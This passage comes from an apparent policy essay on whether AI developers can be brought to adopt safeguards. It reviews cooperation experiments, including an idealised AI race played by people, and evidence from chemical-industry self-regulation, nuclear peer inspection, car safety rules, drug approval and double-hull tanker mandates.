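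In the first round, only 37% of participants chose the community with sanctions. By the last round, 93% were in it, and they contributed an average of 19.3 of their 20 tokens, compared with 3.2 in the other community. People who moved early earned less at first. Before round five, members of the community with sanctions earned about 37 tokens a round, compared with about 43 for the others, but after that the members of the community with sanctions earned more.

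Because the original experiment had only seven groups, Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues repeated it exactly with 1,008 participants in seven European laboratories, in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*. The main result, that most people end up under sanctions and earn more there, met all their criteria for replication in five laboratories. In Oxford only 64% ended up under sanctions, and in Oxford and Warsaw the advantage in earnings was too small to be statistically reliable. The initial reluctance to choose sanctions didn't replicate, since more than half of the participants in every laboratory chose them in the first round. The popular account that people avoid enforcement at first and then learn to want it therefore rests on the original 84 participants, while the finding that most people end up under sanctions looks robust, at least in Europe.

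The design favours sanctions because each fund paid only the members of its own community, so people who stayed outside got nothing from the cooperation inside. This matters a great deal for AI, where a developer that avoids safety rules still benefits if its rivals prevent a disaster, and its own accident could harm the companies that follow the rules. Sanctions would probably win less easily if the two communities shared one fund.

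### A known danger

In a public goods game, each extra contribution always does a little more good. Many fears about AI instead concern a disaster that either happens or doesn't. *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) reports an experiment on a danger of that kind. Each member of a six-person group received €40 and, in each of ten rounds, chose whether to put €0, €2 or €4 into a climate account. If the group's total reached €120, the members kept their remaining money. If it fell short, they lost that money with a probability they had known from the start.

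If members split the target equally, each contributes €20 and keeps €20. The table compares this with what a member could expect to keep if nobody contributed.

| Chance of losing everything if the group misses the target | Kept if everyone gives €20 | Expected if nobody gives | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

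Only the 90% version is a good test of cooperation. At 10%, reaching the target costs members more than they would expect to lose by missing it, so groups that gave up chose sensibly. At 90%, everyone would have been far better off if their group had reached the target, yet half the groups narrowly failed. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* repeated the 90% version and added games with unequal starting sums, from €20 to €60, in which the players shared the effort unfairly.

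Milinski and colleagues told their players the probability of disaster, but AI developers have to estimate it themselves. A developer that estimates it at 10% corresponds to the players in the bottom row of the table, even if the true probability is 90%.

### An unknown threshold

Milinski's players also knew that €120 was enough. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested what happens when players don't know the threshold. When players knew where it was, fear of crossing it turned the negotiation into a coordination game, much like the assurance game, and groups almost always avoided the danger. This was true even when they didn't know how bad crossing it would be. But when they didn't know where the threshold was, the game became a prisoner's dilemma again and cooperation collapsed.

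A variation on Milinski's numbers shows why. Suppose each of the six players has given €20 and has €20 left. If the target is exactly €120, each player's contribution was worth making, because without it the group would have missed the target and that player would have had €40 and a 90% chance of losing it.

Now suppose the target is equally likely to be anywhere between €60 and €180. The €120 has an even chance of being enough. One more euro raises that chance by 1 in 120, which is worth 15 cents to the player who gives it and 90 cents to the six players together. Keeping the euro is worth 55 cents to that player, who has a 55% chance of getting to keep it. Each player therefore stops contributing, although all six would gain if they all gave a little more.

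If the target were somewhere between €110 and €130, the extra euro would be worth 90 cents to the giver alone, and giving it would pay. So cooperation collapses because the range is wide, and a small amount of uncertainty does much less damage.

Nobody knows how much testing or monitoring makes a frontier model safe enough, and the plausible range is wide. Safety research that located the danger more precisely could make it worthwhile for companies to cooperate, even if it made no safeguard cheaper. Barrett and Dannenberg's result suggests that learning how bad a disaster would be helps much less, provided that everyone already considers it bad enough to avoid. A mandatory standard partly substitutes for knowing where the danger begins because the penalty applies at a definite line, though the legislature may draw that line in the wrong place.

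### Tipping points

Other experiments have tested how many people have to change before the rest follow. In *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention* (2018), Centola, Becker and colleagues put 194 people into ten online groups, where players met in pairs and earned money if both gave the same name to a picture. Once a group had settled on a name, planted players began insisting on a different one. The rest of the group adopted the new name when the planted players made up about 25% of the group, but smaller minorities generally failed to bring about the switch.

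The 25% figure that campaigners often cite doesn't carry over to safeguards. In the naming experiment, one name was as good as another, so players lost nothing by switching once enough others had switched. A safeguard may still cost money after everyone has adopted it. If the situation is a prisoner's dilemma, there is no tipping point, because each player does better by defecting however many others cooperate.

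An assurance game has a tipping point, but its position depends on the payoffs, as it did in the hypothetical race between two developers. Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler found a similar dependence in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (2021). Their players gradually came to prefer a new norm but faced a penalty for acting differently from the others. A model that weighed the benefit of changing against this penalty correctly predicted whether a group would abandon the old norm in 96% of cases. Many groups kept a harmful norm even when members set the penalty themselves, because they set it too high. Helping members reach a common understanding of the benefits of changing led most groups to change.

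These results qualify premise 4, that large-scale change is rare or slow, because behaviour in the laboratory often changed quickly. Fehr and Gächter's students changed their behaviour in a single round, and most of Gürerk's participants moved to the community with sanctions within one session. But the experimenters had already done the slow part by writing the rules, building the means of punishment and making sure that it worked, and the participants could not lobby them to stop. The experiments therefore suggest that behaviour can change fast once enforcement exists. They don't show how long a society takes to create that enforcement, so we need historical evidence for that.

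### An AI race with real players

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, a preprint by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, reports the experiment closest to the subject. They recruited participants online and paired them as rival companies, and their main analysis covers 338 people. In each round, a player chose Safe development, which moved the company one step forward, or Unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps and immediately earned 1.4 points more. After the fifth round, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The company in front at the end won 100 points, and tied companies split the prize.

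A winner could then suffer a setback that wiped out its earnings. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a fixed maximum. The maximum was 60% for some pairs and 90% for others, and the researchers later added a 10% version.

These rules make even a tiny lead very valuable. In a nine-round race with the maximum chance of a setback at 90%, two players who always choose Safe earn 59 points each. A player who chooses Unsafe just once against a rival who always chooses Safe wins outright with only a 10% chance of a setback, and can expect about 99 points. If both choose Unsafe throughout, each can expect about 7 points.

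Both of the researchers' main preregistered predictions failed. Players chose Unsafe about as often at 90% as at 60%, and their attitude to risk, measured in an earlier task, didn't predict their choices. The preprint is inconsistent about the 10% version. According to one caption, players chose Unsafe less often there than at the higher risks, but the regressions and the preprint's own model suggest they chose it more often.

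The findings that gave the preprint its title came from later, exploratory analysis. The clearest is that players were more likely to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so, with nearly twice the odds in the fullest versions of the main analysis. A second analysis allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout. There, the estimated effect falls by more than half and just misses the usual standard of statistical significance, so part of the apparent imitation may only reflect which players were paired together.

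The evidence on falling behind is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one further ahead was less likely to choose Unsafe next. This result is barely statistically significant if the analysis includes the player's first move, and not significant otherwise. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against treating these associations as causal.

The experiment therefore provides some support for premise 2, but less than its title suggests. It can't test premise 1, because a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. It also has no regulator. Fernández Domingos and Han list monitoring, liability and coordinated slowdowns among the features to test next, and those experiments would provide more evidence about enforcement.

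### Deciding on behalf of others

Most players in these experiments were students or online volunteers, playing for an hour or two with their own small winnings. An AI executive answers to investors, may have billions at stake, and works under a government that is watching rival governments. Larger stakes could make people more careful or more tempted, and the experiments can't show which.

*Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* examined what happens when people decide for others, using Milinski's game with a 90% chance of loss and 630 students from five German universities. Some groups of 18 chose representatives to play for them, and each group played three games in a row. The players tended to pick selfish representatives, who kept giving little until fairer players made up most of the difference. If boards choose chief executives in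 a similar way, ordinary public goods games make companies look more cooperative than they are. The result also suggests that a joint effort can sometimes succeed despite hard bargainers, as long as others are willing to cover what they don't contribute.

Role-play is closer to the setting of AI but lacks experimental control. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game that academics have been developing since 2019, in which players use cards and dice to play out the future of AI. According to Axios, the sessions support the worry that runaway competition leads to reckless use of unsafe technology. They help identify how a race might go wrong, but the designers wrote the rules with an AI race in mind, and the players know what the game is about.

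## Voluntary safety programmes in other industries

In Fehr and Gächter's experiment, cooperation collapsed when nobody could punish people who gave nothing. The American chemical industry created roughly similar conditions in 1989, when it started a safety programme without penalties. A federal database recorded what each factory released, so economists could compare the companies that took part with those that didn't.

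### Responsible Care

In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole chemical industry's reputation. Favourable opinion of the industry in the United States fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990 (King and Lenox, 2000, *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*). Most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so a company that cleaned up its own plants paid the full cost but shared the better reputation with the whole industry.

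The Chemical Manufacturers Association, a trade body whose roughly 180 members made most of the industry's output, responded with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt. Members promised to follow ten principles and six codes, on subjects such as preventing pollution, protecting workers and planning for emergencies. The codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no targets for results. The pollution code required "ongoing" reductions in waste but set no minimum, and King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices.

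Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. Nobody outside the company had to check it. A member of the association's board described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could in theory expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it hadn't expelled anyone for this when King and Lenox wrote, partly because competition law often stops rivals from jointly punishing one another.

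The association slowly increased the pressure on its members. According to Nash's *Industry Codes of Practice*, at first only a consultant who added up the results knew how any one company was doing. In 1996 the association began giving the names of laggards to a committee of its board, and in 2000 it decided to rank all 191 members on parts of their performance and show them the ranking. Some companies reportedly resigned rather than do more.

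### Members and non-members

King and Lenox studied 3,606 chemical plants owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the firms were in the programme in 1990, and 160 in 1996, but these members owned about a third of the plants. The data came from the Toxic Release Inventory, to which plants above a certain size must report their releases of toxic chemicals each year.

King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its danger, using the spill size that triggers an emergency response. This threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size and line of business would normally release in a given year. A plant that released more than this counted as dirty, and a firm's score was the average for its plants, weighted by size.

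In 1990, members of Responsible Care, the US chemical industry's voluntary programme, polluted more than comparable firms and were larger and better known. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the following years, but members improved more slowly than non-members. Members kept to about their old pace of improvement while the rest of the industry sped up. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may even have helped by turning public attention towards the firms outside it.

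The evidence that membership slowed improvement is weaker than the evidence that it failed to help. When King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself, before and after it joined or left, the slowdown was no longer statistically significant. Few firms joined or left during those years, so this test could easily have missed a real effect.

The harder problem is that firms chose whether to join. If the firms that joined were those that found pollution hardest to cut, they would have improved slowly with or without the programme. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, a working paper covering 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, tried to remove this bias. They looked for influences on a firm's decision to join that had no direct effect on the plant they were studying. For example, a company might join because its New Jersey plant is under local pressure to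 cut pollution. Its Louisiana plant would then enter the programme too, even though conditions in Louisiana had not changed. Comparing such plants with similar plants outside the programme shows the effect of membership itself.

The method assumes that lessons learned in New Jersey don't help the company clean up in Louisiana. They probably do sometimes, but this effect would tend to make the programme look better than it was.

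A simple comparison of members' and non-members' plants would mislead because members started out dirtier, and dirty plants tend to improve faster because they still have cheap improvements to make. Members' pollution per employee fell by 11.8% a year in the 1990s, against 2.6% for non-members. After allowing for members' dirtier start and for self-selection, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found no reduction due to membership. Their main estimate was a small increase that they couldn't distinguish from zero, with a plausible range from a 2% cut to a 12% rise. The 7 to 9% increase in the paper's abstract comes from a further check that estimated the effect separately for different groups of years.

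The estimate in the final version, published in 2013, is about twice as large. In its bigger sample of 3,278 plants, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% on average, while plants in general were cutting theirs by 4% a year. The estimate changed so much between versions that I would not rely on the exact figure, but neither version found that the programme reduced pollution.

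### Joining for cover and slackening inside

Two mechanisms could explain these results. Under adverse selection, poor performers join because membership makes them look like everyone else and lets them cite the programme after an accident as proof that they followed accepted practice. Under moral hazard, a company puts less effort into safety after joining, because membership reduces outside pressure and nobody checks what the company does.

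There is evidence for both self-selection and slackening. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found that members' plants were roughly 20% more polluting before correcting for self-selection, but the gap in the working paper shrank to between 3% and 5% after the correction. Most of the gap therefore seems to reflect which firms were in the programme. The published version reports a larger increase that remains after the correction, which suggests that members slackened.

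The popular version of adverse selection, in which dirty firms join to hide their poor performance, is less well supported. King and Lenox found no sign that dirtier firms joined Responsible Care after 1990 or that cleaner ones left. Many firms were in the programme because they had belonged to the association before the programme existed, so they didn't join for cover, though they may have valued it later.

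### Fewer accidents

Responsible Care has a better record on accidents, which people who cite it as a plain failure tend to leave out. In data on 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001, membership reduced accidents by about 3 per 100 plants a year, or 69%, after a similar correction for self-selection. Matching members' plants with similar non-member plants gives a reduction of only 0.66 per 100. The size of the benefit is therefore very uncertain, but both estimates show a reduction, which the programme achieved without sanctions or outside inspectors.

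Premise 1 offers a likely explanation. An explosion destroys the company's own equipment, injures its workers and stops production, whereas the harm from routine toxic emissions falls mostly on the neighbours. Sharing good practice is enough when a company already wants to prevent the harm and only needs to know how.

### Adding outside auditors

The association, by then renamed the American Chemistry Council, changed the programme in 2002. According to Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), in *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, the share of the programme's activities covered by laws and regulations had risen from 13% in 1988 to 75% by 2002, and companies had little left to gain from belonging.

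From 2005, every member had to be certified by independent, accredited auditors, who visited its headquarters and a sample of its plants. Members had until the end of 2007 to complete the first audits, and must renew their certificates every three years. This is close to an experiment on premise 3, because the programme added outside checking while much else stayed the same.

Third-party certification made no measurable difference. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no statistically significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities. Both studies could have missed a small benefit, but certification clearly didn't make the programme much more effective.

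This may be because the auditors only verified that a company had a system for setting environmental goals and reviewing its progress. They did not require emissions to fall to any particular level, so a company could pass the audit and still pollute heavily.

The evidence is more encouraging for ISO 14001, the international environmental management standard on which the new certificate was modelled. It also concerns management systems rather than results. Vidovic and colleagues reviewed earlier research and judged two studies to be the most systematic. Both found that plants with ISO 14001 certificates cut pollution more than plants without them, though another study found no such link. Auditing management systems may therefore sometimes help, but Responsible Care shows that a company can pass an audit without becoming any cleaner.

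The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6% since 2017. Without figures for comparable non-members, neither this cut nor the much larger fall in the 1990s can show whether the programme was the cause.

### Nuclear operators inspecting one another

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is the usual example of self-regulation that works. American nuclear operators set it up after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in 1979. By 2011 it was inspecting 104 reactors, run by 26 utilities at 66 sites, every 24 months, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*. The inspection teams include staff from other operators' plants, who know where to look for problems.

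INPO gives each nuclear plant a numerical rating, which the industry's joint insurer considers when setting the plant's insurance costs. Chief executives hear INPO's criticism in person. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports that during its first 15 years, INPO persuaded some companies to shut down plants or delay opening them until they had fixed specific safety problems. INPO didn't have this authority from the start. Some members challenged it in its first five years, and senior executives responded with a review that strengthened it, according to slides published by CSIS, a Washington policy institute.

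INPO keeps its reports confidential, but as a last resort it can show its findings on a plant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator. Joseph Rees's detailed 1994 study of INPO calls the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". According to King and Lenox, INPO took its findings to the NRC twice, and in one case the NRC then ordered a shutdown.

Some people doubt that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was a strict regulator. *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who?*, a report by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, accuses the NRC of giving in to the industry in the 1980s and quotes an NRC commissioner who said the same. If the report is right, the regulator behind the industry's own safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), was often reluctant to act. The NRC's power to close a plant may still have been enough to make companies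 cooperate with INPO, even if the NRC seldom used it.

Nuclear operators also had an unusually strong reason to care about one another's safety. Another serious accident anywhere could have turned the public and the government against every reactor in the country. The national commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill concluded that the industry had formed INPO out of self-interest, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety*. Operators also share liability under the federal Price-Anderson Act, which has them all contribute if the damage from one reactor exceeds its own insurance. Devanney, a blogger and a harsh critic of the NRC, argues that this made them each other's insurers, and that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. His blog is a weak source for the history, but shared liability does give operators a reason to police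 one another.

Premise 2 hardly applied to nuclear operators either. Rees noted that government regulation reduced economic competition between them, so a company that closed a reactor for repairs had less reason to fear losing customers to a rival.

The evidence that INPO made reactors safer is weaker than its reputation suggests. Rees judged it highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents, but a case study can't show what would have happened without it. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger explain that controlled comparisons are difficult in concentrated industries because nearly every firm usually joins such a programme at the same time. The NRC was also changing its own rules after Three Mile Island. Much of the other praise comes from the industry or from INPO's leaders. Ellis, who ran INPO, credits the involvement of chief executives, an exclusive focus on nuclear safety, industry support,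 accountability and independence. His explanation is plausible, but he doesn't test it.

The evidence that the arrangement lasts is better. NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report*, published in May 2026, still contains a section written by INPO, more than 45 years after the Three Mile Island accident. Companies can evidently accept intrusive inspection by their peers for decades, at least when it poses little commercial risk to them.

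### The threat of regulation

Companies may join voluntary programmes because they fear the government will otherwise force them to act. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) describe how agencies in Japan and Europe use the threat of stricter rules to encourage firms to join. In other cases, such as Responsible Care, they think a disaster provides the pressure. Nash suggests that industry codes have served mainly to deflect regulation, and only secondarily to reduce environmental harm.

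A threat against a whole industry doesn't solve the collective action problem, though. Suppose 100 equal firms face a new law that would cost each of them 10, and each firm that cleans up, at a cost of 1, lowers the law's chance of passing by one percentage point. If they all clean up, the law will not pass. But a single firm that spends 1 saves itself only 0.1 on average, so it leaves the work to the others. With four firms, each one that cleans up lowers the chance by 25 points and saves itself 2.5 on average, so cleaning up is worth the cost even if no other firm does it. In this invented example, the threat is enough by itself only when there are fewer than ten firms.

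Some economists are more optimistic about larger groups. They theorise that a core of firms with the most to lose from stricter regulation will cut pollution to keep the programme credible, even while others free-ride. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tested this theory and found little sign of such a core. Responsible Care significantly reduced pollution in only about 1% of their yearly observations of members' plants, and the plants that did reduce it tended to be the dirtier ones.

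Governments can also run voluntary programmes. In 1991, the US Environmental Protection Agency launched 33/50, which asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. Companies faced no penalty for refusing to join or for missing the targets. The agency measured cuts against 1988 levels, so reductions made before the programme began counted towards the targets.

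Researchers still disagree about whether 33/50 worked. According to the review by Vidovic and colleagues, Khanna and Damon concluded in 1999 that it reduced pollution, while Gamper-Rabindran in 2006 and Vidovic and Khanna in 2007 found it ineffective. Two of the review's three authors are parties to this dispute. It would be a mistake to cite 33/50 confidently as either a success or a failure.

### What separated the programmes

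A trade association can punish its members, as the chemical distributors' association did after starting its own code in 1991. Nash reports that the association suspended several companies for missing the first deadline for self-assessments, terminated three memberships in 1995, and later terminated nine more because the companies refused on-site audits by outsiders.

The distributors were stricter because their suppliers demanded it. Responsible Care required manufacturers to check the companies that handled their chemicals, and each manufacturer audited distributors in its own way. A single strict audit saved the distributors trouble and helped them keep their suppliers. Nash concludes that codes may work best when large, well-known companies enforce them on their trading partners. However, nobody had measured whether the distributors' code reduced pollution or accidents.

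| Programme | Who checks | Consequence of failing | Evidence of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care before 2005 | Mostly the company itself | Pressure from peers | No cut in pollution, possibly an increase; fewer accidents |
| Responsible Care from 2005 | Outside auditors | Membership at risk in principle | No detectable effect from the audits |
| Distributors' code | Outside auditors | Expulsion, and possible loss of suppliers | Not measured |
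| INPO | Inspectors, including staff from other plants | Dearer insurance, pressure to shut down, a referral to the regulator | Favourable case study, no comparison group |
| 33/50 | No independent check of the pledges | None | Studies disagree |

INPO differs from Responsible Care in too many ways to tell which difference mattered most. It had fewer members, weaker competition, shared liability, expert inspectors and a regulator's backing. The 2005 reform of Responsible Care is more informative because it changed fewer things. It suggests that independent checking achieves little if the auditor looks only at procedures and a poor result has no consequences for the company.

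The record supports premise 3 for harms that fall on outsiders, such as pollution, but much less for accidents that also hurt the company. It also shows that enforcement can start outside government. An insurer or a large supplier can penalise a particular company, which the general threat of regulation doesn't do.

Frontier developers are few, like nuclear operators, but they compete far harder for customers, so copying INPO's inspections would not reproduce the conditions in which INPO succeeded. The results would also depend on what auditors check and whether they can act on what they find. Confirming that a developer has a written testing policy is roughly what the chemical industry's auditors did after 2005. An auditor would be much closer to INPO if it repeated the dangerous-capability tests and could delay a release.

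## Mandatory standards and rapid change in other industries

A firm could stay out of a voluntary programme, or join and do very little. A mandatory standard prevents both, so the remaining doubt is premise 4, that change on this scale is too rare or too slow. Governments may wait years before requiring a safeguard that already exists, and an industry may then need years to comply.

### Seat belts and airbags

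American car makers had offered lap belts as an option since 1949. In November 1965 the lawyer Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which attacked the Chevrolet Corvair and the car industry. General Motors hired private detectives to investigate him and had to apologise at a Senate hearing. The industry offered to set voluntary standards of its own, but Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act in September 1966, ten months after the book came out. By 1968 the federal government required belts in cars, according to ABC17 News.

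A handful of manufacturers changed in two years, but getting the driving public to wear seat belts took more than forty. Safety+Health's *NHTSA: Safer Vehicles Have Saved 600K Lives* reports that fewer than one driver in five used belts in 1984, when New York passed the first state law on wearing them, and that use reached 86% only around 2012.

Airbags involved the same few companies and the same regulator, but requiring them still took almost three decades. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the agency that grew out of the 1966 act, proposed automatic crash protection in 1969. General Motors sold about 10,000 cars with airbags in the mid-1970s, but manufacturers lobbied against a requirement and successive administrations delayed it. Transportation Secretary Brock Adams ordered automatic protection in 1977, and the Reagan administration cancelled the order in 1981.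 In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that the administration had cancelled it without good reason.

The 1984 compromise required manufacturers to phase in airbags or automatic belts unless states with two-thirds of the population made people wear ordinary belts. Car makers that opposed airbags therefore paid for a campaign for seat belt laws. In 1991 Congress required airbags in all new cars by the 1998 model year.

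NHTSA's *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* credits the agency's standards with preventing more than 860,000 deaths between 1968 and 2019. That figure is too high, because manufacturers fitted some of the features before any rule required it. *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS for Passenger Cars* (Simons, Blincoe and Kahane, 2024), a report for the same agency, attributes 63% of the benefits, by value, to the rules and 37% to voluntary fitting. If the prevented deaths divide in the same proportion, the rules prevented about 540,000. This split is rough, since a company may fit a feature early because it expects a rule.

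Kahane's *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* used a model to estimate the totals, combining NHTSA's evaluations of individual technologies with records of fatal crashes. It estimated that the technologies saved 613,501 lives from 1960 to 2012, more than 330,000 of them through seat belts, according to Global NCAP's *Vehicle Safety Technology Has Saved Over 600,000 Lives Since 1960 Says NHTSA*. The journalist Christopher Jensen reported that NHTSA admits no database could support an exact count.

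The benefits would have to be greatly overestimated to change the conclusion, though. Simons and colleagues put the cost over 52 years at about $1 trillion and the benefits at $17.3 trillion. Most of that $17.3 trillion is the value they place on life and health, but avoided economic losses, such as medical bills and lost work, come to $3.7 trillion on their own.

The 37% figure is also evidence against a strict reading of premise 1. A seat belt protects the person who buys the car, so a manufacturer can sell it as a benefit. Seat belts do nothing for pedestrians, who are the subject of the best-known objection to the rules.

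### Peltzman's objection

In *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), the economist Sam Peltzman argued that people who feel safer drive more dangerously, and reported evidence broadly consistent with drivers taking more risks once car safety regulations were in place. He explains in a Chicago Booth interview, *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, that he had a research assistant estimate how many people would have died without the regulations and compare this with the actual number. They found no benefit. *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (Robertson, 1977) summarises his claim that more deaths among people outside the car cancelled out the gain for those inside.

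If that were right, mandatory standards could spread quickly and still achieve nothing. Later researchers mostly found that the offsetting was small. Garbacz's *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (1985) re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found that the laws had substantially reduced deaths, with little or no offsetting. Crandall and Graham's *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (1984) found some offsetting, but the engineering gains were much larger.

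The effect of seat belt use is easier to isolate because American states passed their belt laws in different years. Bruce Schneier's *Seat Belt Usage and Compensating Behavior* quotes the abstract of a study by Alma Cohen and Liran Einav that compared states over time. The study found that wearing belts reduces total traffic deaths, though by much less than NHTSA had assumed, and found no significant evidence that it makes drivers more dangerous to others.

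Peltzman's mechanism still operates in some settings. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* finds that Formula One drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer, and estimates that safety changes between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. Racing drivers win by taking risks, so they have an unusually strong incentive to drive faster when their cars are safer. Ordinary commuters lack that incentive, which may be why the effect nearly disappears in road data. Peltzman now calls his own study "a primitive piece of work", but he still holds that a rule forbids a choice without removing the incentive to make it.

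### Testing medicines before sale

In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company dissolved a new antibacterial drug in diethylene glycol, an industrial solvent, and sold it as a syrup. The syrup killed more than 100 people, many of them children. The company had checked its flavour but not its toxicity, and no law required a toxicity test. A bill to tighten the drug laws had been stuck in Congress since 1933, where its opponents included makers of patent medicines. Congress passed it in June 1938, less than a year after the first deaths, adding a requirement that manufacturers submit evidence of a new drug's safety before selling it.

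The next big change came in 1962. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, mainly because he thought its prices were too high, and his bill to regulate it was in trouble. That July, American newspapers reported that thalidomide, a sedative widely sold in Europe, had caused thousands of babies to be born with missing or shortened limbs. They also reported that Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had kept it off the American market by repeatedly asking for better evidence of safety. Congress passed the bill within three months. Manufacturers now had to show in controlled studies that a new drug worked, and wait for the FDA to approve it before selling it. The final law left out the measures on prices and patents, which the industry had fought hardest.

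Congress responded to the thalidomide crisis by requiring proof that drugs were effective, because that requirement was in the bill it had ready. The requirement fitted the crisis rather badly, since the problem with thalidomide was safety, and the 1938 law had already enabled Kelsey to stop the drug.

Every new drug had to meet the standard immediately, but reviewing older drugs took many years. Expert panels began in 1966 with drugs approved between 1938 and 1962. By 1984, the FDA had dealt with about 3,400 products and found roughly 1,000 ineffective. Identifying them was a substantial benefit, because millions of people had been paying for medicines that did not work.

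But the law also delayed useful drugs or kept them off the market. Peltzman calculated in 1973 that the number of new drugs introduced each year had fallen by more than half since 1962, and concluded that the law did patients more harm than good. His critics replied that the decline had started before 1962 and happened in other countries too, and that some of the missing drugs would not have worked.

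William Wardell, a pharmacologist, compared the United States with Britain and found that British patients got many drugs years earlier, a gap that became known as the drug lag. He estimated that one of these drugs, the heart drug practolol, could save 10,000 American lives a year, but British doctors had to stop using it widely in the mid-1970s because it damaged some patients' eyes. The drug lag still led to deaths, but nobody can say how many, partly because a patient who dies for lack of an unapproved drug looks like any other patient who dies of the disease.

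Some of the delay came from a shortage of reviewers and had little to do with the standard itself. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge manufacturers fees to hire more reviewers, and typical review times roughly halved over the following decade.

### A second hull for oil tankers

A single-hull tanker has one layer of steel between the oil and the sea, and a double hull adds a second, with a gap between them. The United States had pressed for double bottoms in the 1970s, but an international conference in February 1978 adopted a weaker requirement. New crude carriers of 20,000 tons and above had to place their ballast tanks where they would protect the cargo, according to UK Parliament's *Oil tankers*.

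In March 1989 the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska and spilled more than 11 million gallons of oil. Brock Adams, who had ordered automatic crash protection as Transportation Secretary, was by then a senator. He had long supported double hulls, and he introduced a bill to require them on new tankers. Shipping executives objected along the lines of premise 2. That June, the Los Angeles Times article *Industry Balks at Proposed Tanker Law* reported their prediction that foreign owners would send their old ships to the United States and build cheaper single-hull tankers for other countries. An analyst thought a second hull would add $16 million to the cost of a supertanker, which was $70 million to $80 million.

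Other opponents asked for more time. Writing for the American Petroleum Institute, O'Keefe (1990) said in *Double Hulls, Double Bottoms* that the industry did not oppose double hulls but that Congress should wait for all the evidence. Tanker owners ranked a complete double hull last among ten design options in a survey described in Oil & Gas Journal's *API Conference Highlights Tanker Designs, Spill Plans*. The Oil Pollution Act took 18 months to pass, even though both parties, the industry and environmental groups agreed that some law was needed (Mulkern, 2010, *How Long to Pass an Oil Spill Bill?*).

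The rest of the world followed sooner than the executives expected. In 1992 governments amended the main international treaty on pollution from ships to require double hulls on new tankers. The head of the American delegation said the new rules rested on the same principles as the American act, according to MarineLink's *Double Hull Update*. *A Final Farewell to Single-Hull Oil Tankers* (Helton, 2014) reports that countries with over 99% of merchant tonnage had ratified the treaty by the time the American phase-out ended. The United States bought so much oil that owners had good reason to build ships it would accept. The executives had a point about old ships, though, because an exemption let large single-hull tankers keep unloading offshore until 2015.

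A committee of the US National Academies later found that double hulls cost less than the industry had feared. They added 9% to 17% to the price of a tanker, while the analyst's figures had implied 20% or more. Replacing the whole world fleet with double-hulled tankers and running them would cost about $30 billion extra over 20 years, or 10 cents a barrel, which was at most 1% of the delivered cost of oil.

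Compliance was the slow part, because ships last for decades and scrapping the old ones at once would have disrupted world trade. Double-hull tankers grew from 4% of the world fleet in 1990 to only 10% in 1994. The American phase-out of single-hull tankers did not end until January 2015. In 2004, halfway through the phase-out, the single-hull *Athos I* struck a submerged anchor in the Delaware River and caused a large spill.

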